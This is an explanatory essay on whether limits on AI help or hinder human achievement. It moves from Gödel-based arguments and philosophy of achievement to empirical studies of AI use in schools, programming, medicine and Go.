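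Other critics focus on the argument's notion of truth. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro points out that the argument seems to let statements about truth apply to themselves without restriction, which makes its premises inconsistent. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern finds a theory of truth in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

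Penrose went on to claim that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, possibly quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. There is little reason to accept this without his argument from Gödel's theorem. Even if he were right, engineers might learn to build a device that uses the same processes, though it would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

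### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's conclusion was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" even within pure mathematics, or no human proof could ever settle certain problems about whole-number solutions to equations, which he called absolutely unsolvable.

Koellner sets out the reasoning with three sets of statements. T is all the truths of arithmetic, K is everything an ideal human mind could ever prove, and F is everything some particular machine can prove. If K contains only truths and the mind is equivalent to the machine, so that K = F, then F also contains only truths. By the first incompleteness theorem, F then leaves out at least one truth, φ, and so does K. K also leaves out the negation of φ, which is false, so no human proof could ever show whether φ is true.

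Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem, but he did not claim to have proved either. Later results suggest that he was right to be careful. William Reinhardt showed that an ideal mind could be equivalent to a machine without contradicting the usual assumptions about proof and truth. Timothy Carlson showed that such a mind could even know that it was equivalent to some machine, though it could not know which one. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) analysed Penrose's new argument in a richer system and found it invalid there. Neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted in that system.

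The disjunction is controversial, and Avron (2020) lists several of its critics. One difficulty is that it concerns an ideal mind that never dies or makes mistakes. In Koellner's version, this mind knows every truth of pure logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument, but doubts that the debate makes sense in these terms.

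If the mind surpasses every machine, then logic does not limit people in the way it limits computers. But this would not put any particular theorem beyond all machines, because an engineer can always give a machine one more true axiom. People would also still have some limits. Turing considered an imaginary computer with an "oracle" that solves the halting problem for ordinary computers. Even this computer can't solve its own halting problem, as a presentation from the HPC User Forum notes.

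If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, people have a permanent limit too, and machines can give them only limited help. A machine might have φ among its axioms and print it, but no human could prove that φ is true. Both halves of the disjunction may be true, in which case people surpass every machine but still can't solve every problem.

None of this has much bearing on present mathematics. The Navier–Stokes question stayed open for decades, but the obstacle can't have been logical, because a proof existed. Mathematicians and AI systems that work from the same axioms can in principle prove exactly the same theorems, and they differ only in which ones they find and how quickly. Krajewski, in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines*, similarly thinks that Gödel's limits on formal methods have very little to do with the practice of mathematics or computing.

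### Physical limits and limits people choose

Physics also limits both people and machines, though machines can send signals faster. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. In a chip that performs three billion steps a second, a signal can travel at most 10 centimetres during each step. The fastest human nerves carry signals at about 120 metres a second, roughly 2.5 million times slower than light.

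Energy also limits computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so by this rule it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A data centre using a billion watts could erase 50 million times as many. Real brains and computers are far less efficient than this, and a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid this limit. But the law allows a machine to do much more than a brain if it can use more energy.

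Such laws apply to people and machines alike, whether or not people depend on machines, so they do not show how limits that people choose to impose on machines would affect people. The speed of light limits both cars and runners, but a speed limit on cars slows only the people who need a car, such as those who drive to work. Similarly, a ban on computers would deprive mathematicians of every proof that takes too long to check by hand, whether or not Lucas was right about minds and machines.

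## How a limit on machines can reduce or increase what people achieve

In many cases, banning a machine only reduces what people can do, because they were already free not to use it. Mathematicians who prefer to work by hand, for example, can do so whether or not anyone has a computer. This is the best general argument that limits on machines reduce what people can achieve, but it fails in some competitions, for people with imperfect self-control, and for achievements that consist of doing something without the machine.

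### The argument from extra options

Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a note for a philosophy course, summarises the reasoning. People who don't want an extra option can ignore it and be no worse off, and people who do want it will be better off. In mathematical terms, let S be all the ways of pursuing a goal without a machine, M the ways that use it, and v(s) how good the result of each way is. Then

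max v(s) over S and M together ≥ max v(s) over S alone

The best item on a list can't get worse when someone makes the list longer.

Even if the argument always held, it would show only that people achieve at least as much without a limit on machines as with one. That means limits never help, but it doesn't mean every limit reduces what people achieve. If the best method doesn't use a machine, for example, banning that machine makes no difference.

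It also assumes that people choose the best method available to them, that the old methods still work as well as they did before the machine arrived, and that a result counts the same whether or not a machine helped. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin denied that having more choices is always better. But in some cases all three assumptions seem to hold, and then a limit can greatly reduce what people achieve.

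### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours on a map of England. He asked whether this was true of every map. Kempe's 1879 proof was wrong, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used his strategy in the proof they completed in 1976.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Any map with fewer countries needs at most four colours. Kempe looked for a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, but this smallest five-colour map can't contain any. If such a list exists, no map needs five colours, so four are always enough.

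A country with three neighbours, for example, cannot appear in the smallest map that needs five colours. If it did, the rest of the map could be coloured with four. The three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, leaving one for the country itself, so the whole map would need only four. Kempe's list of arrangements consisted of a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, but his argument failed for five.

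Appel and Haken replaced that case with larger arrangements. To show that every map contained one, they gave each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. In the maps that matter for the proof, the charges add up to 12. Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country must still have a positive charge. They listed the arrangements that could surround such a country and adjusted the rules for moving charge until they could rule out every one.

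Ruling out an arrangement means checking the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it, and each extra country in the ring made the check take about four times as long. Appel and Haken estimated that an arrangement with a ring of 18 would take over 100 hours, so a thousand such arrangements would take more than 11 years. They found a list of 1,482 arrangements with rings of no more than 14. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers, and they thought it virtually impossible for anyone to verify this part by hand.

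The University of Illinois also let a small group of researchers share its spare computer time, a policy Appel and Haken called essential to their success. If the university had kept its computers for teaching, it would probably have delayed their proof without knowing it.

Fifty years later, nobody has found a correct proof that doesn't use a computer, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's new proof uses more than 8,200 arrangements and has to cover over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods. Checking them one at a time, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years, so the paper groups them in a way that a 256-core computer could finish in a couple of hours. The proof also gives a faster way to colour maps. For n countries, the number of steps grows roughly as n log n instead of n². For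 a million countries, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

Computers haven't stopped mathematicians looking for a short proof of the four-colour theorem, though someone who favours limits could reply that one may exist and that they would have looked harder for it without computers. Carsten Thomassen, who worked on the new proof, still wants one without a computer and says he will never stop thinking about it, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). The computer scientist Georges Gonthier wrote in *Formal Proof* that the triumph of 1976 had "a hint of defeat" because a computer had done the proof. Anyone who feels that way can still look for a better proof, and Appel and Haken's success took away only the chance to be first.

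### A race that both sides would rather run without machines

Suppose two laboratories are competing for a grant that pays for ten months of research. Each can write its own application or pay an AI service to write a more persuasive one. The service costs as much as three months of research and does nothing to improve the research itself. If both laboratories make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one uses AI, it wins. The table shows how many months of research each can expect after paying any fee, with laboratory A first:

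| | B writes its own | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes its own** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A uses AI** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gains two months of research by using AI, whatever B does. It expects seven months instead of five if B doesn't use AI, and two instead of zero if B does. The same is true of B, so both use AI and expect two months each. If a rule stopped both from using it, they would expect five months each, and the expected total would rise from four months to ten.

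The extra-options argument fails here because the old option has lost its value. Either laboratory can still write its own application, but doing so is worth five months if the other does the same and nothing if the other uses AI.

More generally, if the prize is worth V and the machine costs c, both sides will use it whenever c is less than V/2, and each will lose c. If the service cost more than five months of research, neither laboratory would buy it, so the rule would have no effect.

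The rule has to cover both laboratories. A ban on A alone would leave A with nothing and B with seven months. The rule also needs enforcement, because each laboratory can still gain two months by cheating. If the funder catches one cheat in four, the penalty must outweigh eight months of research to deter cheating.

The result changes if the machine does something useful. Suppose the AI also improves each laboratory's existing research by the equivalent of four months. When both use it, each now expects six months instead of two, which is more than the five they would get under a ban. So competition is a good reason for a limit only when the machine mainly helps rivals take a fixed prize, such as a grant or a title, from each other. The search for a cure is different because patients gain whoever finds it first. Races between AI developers may have some features of both kinds of competition.

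### Self-control and fading skills

*Harmful Options*, an essay on the website LessWrong, explains the intuition behind the argument that a rational agent who knows a new option is worse can carry on as before. But people often choose options they know are worse.

Suppose a student has to hand in the answer to a problem. Working it out will take 4 units of effort one evening and give her skill worth 6 units later. She can also get the answer from a chatbot, which takes no effort but teaches her nothing. Like many people, she gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. A week in advance, both the effort and the skill are in the future, so they count as 2 and 3, and she plans to do the work. On the evening itself, the effort counts as 4 and the skill still counts as 3, so she asks the chatbot. Without the chatbot, she would have done the work and ended up 2 units better off.

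This supports some kind of limit, but not necessarily a ban. The student could install a program that blocks the chatbot until the next day, without limiting anyone else. A developer could build a tutor that gives hints before answers. A general ban would help her, but it would also take the chatbot from students who use it only to check finished work.

A machine can also leave people worse off when each decision to use it is sensible. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in good practice is right in 90%. In any single case, the patient does better with the program. But suppose that after relying on it for years, the doctor is right only 70% of the time without it. If the program is available for a share a of cases, the average accuracy is

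95a + 70(1 − a)

This average is higher than 90% only if the program is available for more than 80% of cases. At 75%, the average is 88.75%, so patients would have done better if the doctor had never relied on the program. Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people lose, which probably varies a great deal between tasks. If the loss is large, the doctor could diagnose some cases alone to stay in practice, which would be a much smaller limit than giving up the program.

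### Obstacles that people choose

Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed that no single feature is common to all games. In *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits (2005) disagreed and defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In the longer version of his definition, every game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as being on the far side of a finishing line. The rules forbid some of the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as cutting across the middle of the track. Players accept these rules because there would be no game without them. A mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride (New Statesman, 2019), and chess players don't wish they could move their rooks diagonally.

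Allowing a machine doesn't give people another way to do such activities. For example, someone who takes a helicopter to the summit hasn't climbed the mountain.

Tournament chess forbids players to consult an engine during a game. By Suits's definition, this ban is another unnecessary obstacle, like the rule about rooks. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose games can last for months, allows engines, and nearly all its games at the highest level now end in draws. The two forms of chess test different skills, so a player who is good at one may not be good at the other.

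A climber who wants to reach the summit unaided can turn down a helicopter without anyone having to ban helicopters. A chess player who wants an unaided contest can't secure one just by refusing to use an engine, because the opponent might use one. A tournament ban on engines defines what the players are trying to achieve, and it also keeps each player from having to use an engine because the other might.

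### Bradford and the achievement gap

Suits's definition fits chess better than medicine or farming, where rules don't create most of the obstacles. Bradford's account covers all three. She says an achievement must be difficult and must result partly from the person's competence. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for someone with one arm. Luck can also play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin, but winning a lottery isn't an achievement because it takes no competence.

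The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm used a similar account to argue that automation creates an "achievement gap" at work. They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it other than by luck, how much effort or commitment it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They think automation threatens the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may walk as far as before, but no longer decides anything. They argue that even AlphaGo's designers can't claim its winning moves as their own.

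Appel and Haken's proof suggests that the gap doesn't always appear. The computer did work that nobody could have done by hand, but Appel and Haken still had plenty of difficult work to do. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and changed their procedure some 500 times. Some of the credit belongs to their program, which, after two years of improvements, began to find strategies that were often cleverer than those they would have tried. But without a computer they would have achieved much less. A gap is more likely when a machine takes over the difficult part of a job that people could already do and leaves them only the easy part.

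Workers usually can't decline to use a machine, because their employer decides how they work. This removes the main support for the argument that machines give people extra options, but it doesn't show that a ban would be better. Danaher and Nyholm suggest other responses, such as giving people more control over their remaining tasks, leaving some creative work to them, or helping them achieve things outside work. Even if people achieve less in some jobs, they may not achieve less overall, because the same machines may create difficult work elsewhere.

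On Bradford's account, the difficulty of a task is one reason to do it, but other reasons often outweigh it. The account seems to imply that people should make life harder for themselves, for example by giving up washing machines, which hardly anyone thinks they have a reason to do. Bradford accepts that washing clothes by hand would be an achievement because it is difficult, and she points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. But she thinks that people usually have more valuable things to do with their time, including other achievements.

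### Purpose when no effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines the extreme case of this problem, a "post-instrumental" world in which people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, so that no practical purpose requires human effort.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two levels of human redundancy, according to a review by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024). In shallow redundancy, which Bostrom considers relatively superficial, machines take only people's jobs, and people can turn to hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, even the effort people put into improving themselves becomes unnecessary. Tiny robots could exercise their bodies while they slept, and machines could write new knowledge directly into their brains.

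One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose", which resembles Suits's idea of a game. People still find meaning in climbing Mount Everest, for example, though there is no need to climb it now. The Independent describes another answer, which depends on personal ties. A handmade gift can express the maker's feeling for a particular person, but a better gift from a machine would not.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* questions whether sport would survive. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each could lift, a weightlifting contest would hold little interest. Competitors could refuse to use the computer, but they would find it hard to forget that the answer was available.

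The same review points to Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without machines. Some climbers may feel that a climb counts only if they could really die. For them, knowing that a machine would catch them changes the climb even if they never fall. This is a more direct counterexample to the extra-options argument than chess, because it doesn't depend on a rival or on weakness of will. An option the climber never uses makes her achievement smaller in her own eyes. Such a zone would also raise the hard question of whether anyone should rescue a climber who falls and changes her mind.

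Hammerton reports that, in the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's world could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that great pleasure and beauty could make up for some loss of meaning. As Hammerton points out, Bostrom doesn't work out how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, so it remains unclear whether the gains would justify the loss.

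### A cure is not worth more for being hard to find

If effort gives people purpose, they might want to limit machines to preserve that purpose. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year. An AI system could find a cure now, and human researchers would find the same cure in thirty years. Stopping the AI would give some researchers thirty years of difficult and absorbing work, but 30,000 people would die before the cure arrived.

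Suits's theory supports this reply. He wrote that outside games, people regard adding unnecessary obstacles as "a decidedly irrational thing to do" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). Bradford can agree too, because she never claimed that the value of doing something difficult outweighs everything else.

The reply is convincing for cures because nearly all their value lies in the product. It doesn't work against the ban on engines in chess, because the final position of the pieces is of no use to anyone. Mathematics is somewhere in between. Appel and Haken's proof settled whether four colours are enough for any map, but mathematicians also wanted a simple reason why, which a longer computation doesn't provide.

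The researchers in the example would still lose the chance to be the ones who found the cure. They could refuse to look at the answer and search for it anyway, but their work would then be a game in Suits's sense, and most of them probably took up medicine for other reasons. A human rival who found the cure first would take away the same chance, yet few people think that is a reason to hold back rivals. Bostrom's problem is serious because superintelligent machines might take away such chances in every field at once. That is a good reason to look for other sources of purpose, but it hardly justifies leaving people ill.

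### Limits on use and limits on what people build

Chess shows that people can protect an unaided achievement without limiting what engineers build. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess engines have since become far stronger than any person. The rules ban engine help only during games, so people still compete for human titles and use engines to prepare at home. If governments had banned the engines themselves, the titles would have been no harder to win, and players would have lost a very strong training tool.

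The tournament rule doesn't preserve everything players may value. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became number one he would not be at the top. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, an editorial, argues that game-playing AI has encouraged people to think of play as only making legal moves to win, when people get much more from playing each other. That may be true, but Lee had wanted to be the best, and no tournament rule could give him that. Only a limit on building Go programs could have kept him at the top, and it would have done so by preventing a stronger player from being built, without making him any better at Go.

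Limits on use also depend on someone being able to check that people follow them. Organisers can search chess players for hidden devices, but a teacher often can't tell whether a student used AI to write an essay at home. Having students write the essay in an exam hall would usually be much easier than restricting what developers can build.

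## Human performance when AI was added, restricted or withdrawn

Researchers can best test how a limit on machines affects people by giving some people a machine, giving others a restricted version or nothing, and comparing what they achieve. They have run a few such experiments, mostly since 2023, and have also studied people who lost a tool they were used to. The results depend on whether researchers measured the work people did with the machine, their skill without it, or the novelty of what they produced.

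### A chatbot, a tutor or neither

The most direct test so far took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised problems and took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely matched one they had practised.

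Some classes practised with only their notes and a textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores without AI and the estimated effect of each program. Together they imply these averages:

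| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils who used GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well in the exam as those who had used no AI.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed learning mainly because pupils used it as a crutch, rather than because it misled them. It did make mistakes. When the researchers repeatedly sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the researchers found that its errors in reasoning hurt pupils' practice scores much more than their scores on the matching exam problems, which is why they think misleading answers were not the main cause.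 Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

The restricted machine seems to have served people better than the unrestricted one. However, teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which GPT Base lacked. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of withholding answers. It also compared pupils within a single session, so it does not show how much they remembered a month later.

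### Assisted output during Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted about four weeks. Several groups of researchers used it as a natural experiment by comparing the change in Italy with the change in countries that had no ban. For example, if the share of programmers active on a given day had fallen from 24% to 23% in Italy but from 24% to 22% elsewhere, they would have attributed an increase of one percentage point to the ban, because Italy would presumably have fallen to 22% without it.

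Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it measures only whether they released a new version of some software, which they did on about one day in 40. The researchers found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, either for these users or for those who listed no organisation.

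Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They compared more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Their main estimate is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the chance that a user produced something on a given day.

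Less experienced users even seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Experienced users did less of the fairly routine work of resolving reported problems. One explanation for the beginners' improvement is that ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in 2023 and they could not spot the faults. It may also have distracted them, and the data can't show which explanation is right. "Less experienced" means only that the account dated from 2017 or later, so this group could include people with years of practice.

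Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that four days is too short a period, because programmers plan, write, test and revise software over weeks. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing each other's code, rose by 9.6%. ChatGPT raised productivity most among less experienced developers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

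Both results could be right if beginners did better for a few days and then fell behind. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, the gain was largest on the second day and then shrank. But the two research teams also measured productivity differently, and neither could tell how useful the code was. Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, saved changes and requests to merge code, all of which a programmer can increase without writing anything useful.

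Investors may have expected larger losses than programmers suffered. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and nobody knew in April how long the ban would last or whether stricter rules would follow.

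The ban was also easy to avoid. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy within days. Other chatbots and GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, remained available. The studies therefore measured the effect of losing convenient access to one product, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing every such tool.

### More code, but few more releases

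Bonabi and colleagues cite one experiment in which developers using Copilot finished an assigned programming task about 56% faster than those without it, and another in which developers with AI at two companies completed about 26% more tasks. METR got a very different result in 2025 when it studied 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

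The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. They knew their projects very well, so a model from early 2025 could add little to what they knew, and they spent time checking and correcting its code. The result may not apply to beginners or to later models. But it shows that people can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them, so surveys of users are weak evidence of what they would lose if AI were limited.

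In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the people who would lose most from a limit were the least likely to take part fully. METR thought that the experiment probably understated the benefit for this reason.

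Speed on single tasks may matter less than what people eventually finish. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At 180%, programmers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release as they did without AI (2.8/1.3).

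Some of the extra code may have made each release better, and some may have been waste. Amdahl's law is another likely reason for the gap, because programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to publish it. Downloads did not rise, perhaps because users have limited time and new programs partly compete for it, as the laboratories in the earlier example competed for one grant. If so, society would lose less from a limit on coding tools than the loss of code suggests.

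### When people and machines work together

A person with a machine can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, a program 90%, and the doctor using the program 85%. The program has helped the doctor, but the doctor would diagnose more cases correctly by never overruling it.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed this difference in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pools 106 experiments. They called it augmentation when a person working with AI beat the person alone, and synergy when the pair also beat the AI alone. On average, they found augmentation but not synergy, with the pair scoring 0.64 standard deviations above the person alone and 0.23 below the better of the two working alone.

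People working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A person can only improve on the AI's answers by knowing which ones to reject, and this is hard for someone who is worse at the task. Pairs also did worse than the better partner when they had to make a decision, such as whether a photograph was fake, and showed more promise when they had to create something, such as a text.

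In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Engines have since become so strong that a person can rarely improve on their moves.

This is relevant to proposals for tool AI that leave every final decision to a person. Such a rule may improve results when the machine is worse than the person, but may lower them when the machine is much better. Even then, people may still want the rule for safety or accountability.

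A more recent trial shows that dividing the work between AI and human tutors can help pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a test of LearnLM, an AI tutor, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted each message, and a human tutor could change it before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with almost no changes. Pupils taught this way were as good at correcting their mistakes as pupils who had only a human tutor. They also solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% after human tutoring alone.

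The trial did not test LearnLM without supervision, so it is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. Tutors worked in both conditions and may have picked up good explanations from LearnLM, which would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

### Unaided skill in medicine

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' own skill after four Polish centres introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI for some other patients.

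The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unassisted procedures. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on loss of skill in its literature search. The study was not a randomised trial, and the review warns that the patients may have differed between the two periods or that detection was already changing for other reasons.

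A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test to confirm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

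The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may fall while doctors use AI regularly and recover after they stop. That would fit both results, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a serious lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its estimate is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, or a rise to about 31%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

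The trial also gives a reason not to remove AI from everyone to protect skill. Less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients while they had AI, and there was no clear sign that their skills declined afterward.

### Unaided skill in study

How students use AI seems to matter most. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, either with or without an ordinary chatbot. Everyone then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher at first, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60% of the class. A smaller gain remained after a week.

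This seems to contradict the Turkish result, but the tasks differed. Pupils learn mathematics largely by solving problems, so a chatbot that supplies the answer deprives them of practice. The undergraduates had to learn facts and ideas, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the learning more. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use AI, so those who used it for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

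Studies of ordinary homework are less encouraging. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes one that followed more than 26,000 pupils in central China for 30 months. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their exam scores had fallen by 20%, with the best pupils losing most. Pupils who turn to AI may already be losing interest in school, so the study is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment. But the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a week-long experiment could not have detected it.

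In an economics course at Brown University, the average mark fell from 96% on a take-home exam to 48.6% on a supervised one. The professor, Roberto Serrano, suspected that most of the class had used ChatGPT at home. The gap is a poor measure of how much skill students lost, because the first mark partly measured ChatGPT's ability.

### What Go and chess players learned from stronger machines

In these classroom studies, AI mainly helped people do things their teachers could already do, but Go and chess players can study machines that play better than any human.

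Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades but rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

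Players made these moves without help, so this is evidence that a stronger machine can raise unaided skill. But the study compares one period with another, and players may have improved partly for other reasons. Some of the gain may also come from memorization. A professional who learns the openings a program plays most often will score well on a measure based on such a program, without necessarily understanding why the moves work.

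Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero was trained in chess without human games, so some of what it had learned might be new to people. The researchers searched its network for patterns of activity that accompanied its choice of one plan over another, and treated these as concepts. They discarded any that were already common in human games or that they couldn't teach to a weaker version of the network through examples.

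Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. Answers counted as correct if they matched the move AlphaZero chose, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to predict its choices. Even so, the result suggests that people can learn to use some of what a machine discovers by itself, as long as someone finds a way to teach it.

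### Novelty

AI seems to have made human play in Go more original as well as better. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it took a game into a sequence not found in their records of earlier games. Novel moves became more common after 2016, and they also became better. Professionals may have copied many of them from programs, in which case the players did not come up with those moves themselves. AlphaGo's success may also have encouraged players to try moves that their teachers had told them to avoid.

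Results for language models are less favourable. Bocconi University describes an experiment with more than a thousand students, in which some had ChatGPT and some had training in causal reasoning. Those with ChatGPT received higher marks for their work, but their ideas were no more or less varied than before. The students with training produced ideas that differed more from each other's.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who could see story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers judged more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the ideas, even though doing so made the collection more uniform.

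The difference may be because the writers, unlike Go players, had no final score to show which new ideas worked. They also got their suggestions from one model, which tends to give similar answers to similar requests. But the Go study covers years of professional practice, while the story experiment covers a single short task, so writers who had years to learn from AI might also become more original.

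### Why these results don't extend to far stronger systems

Most of these experiments used machines much weaker than today's, and the effect of a limit can change direction as machines improve. In 2010 Go programs played well below professional level, and professionals would probably have played no differently without them. By 2021 the same restriction would have taken away their best training tool. Nobody could have predicted this by averaging the earlier studies, however many games they covered.

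The evidence from GPT Base has the same problem, because a trial of GPT-4 does not show how a much better program would affect pupils. A program that answers half of a class's problems wrongly may harm pupils who rely on it. A much better one could explain each problem in the way that suits each pupil, but it could also make pupils give up on mathematics altogether.

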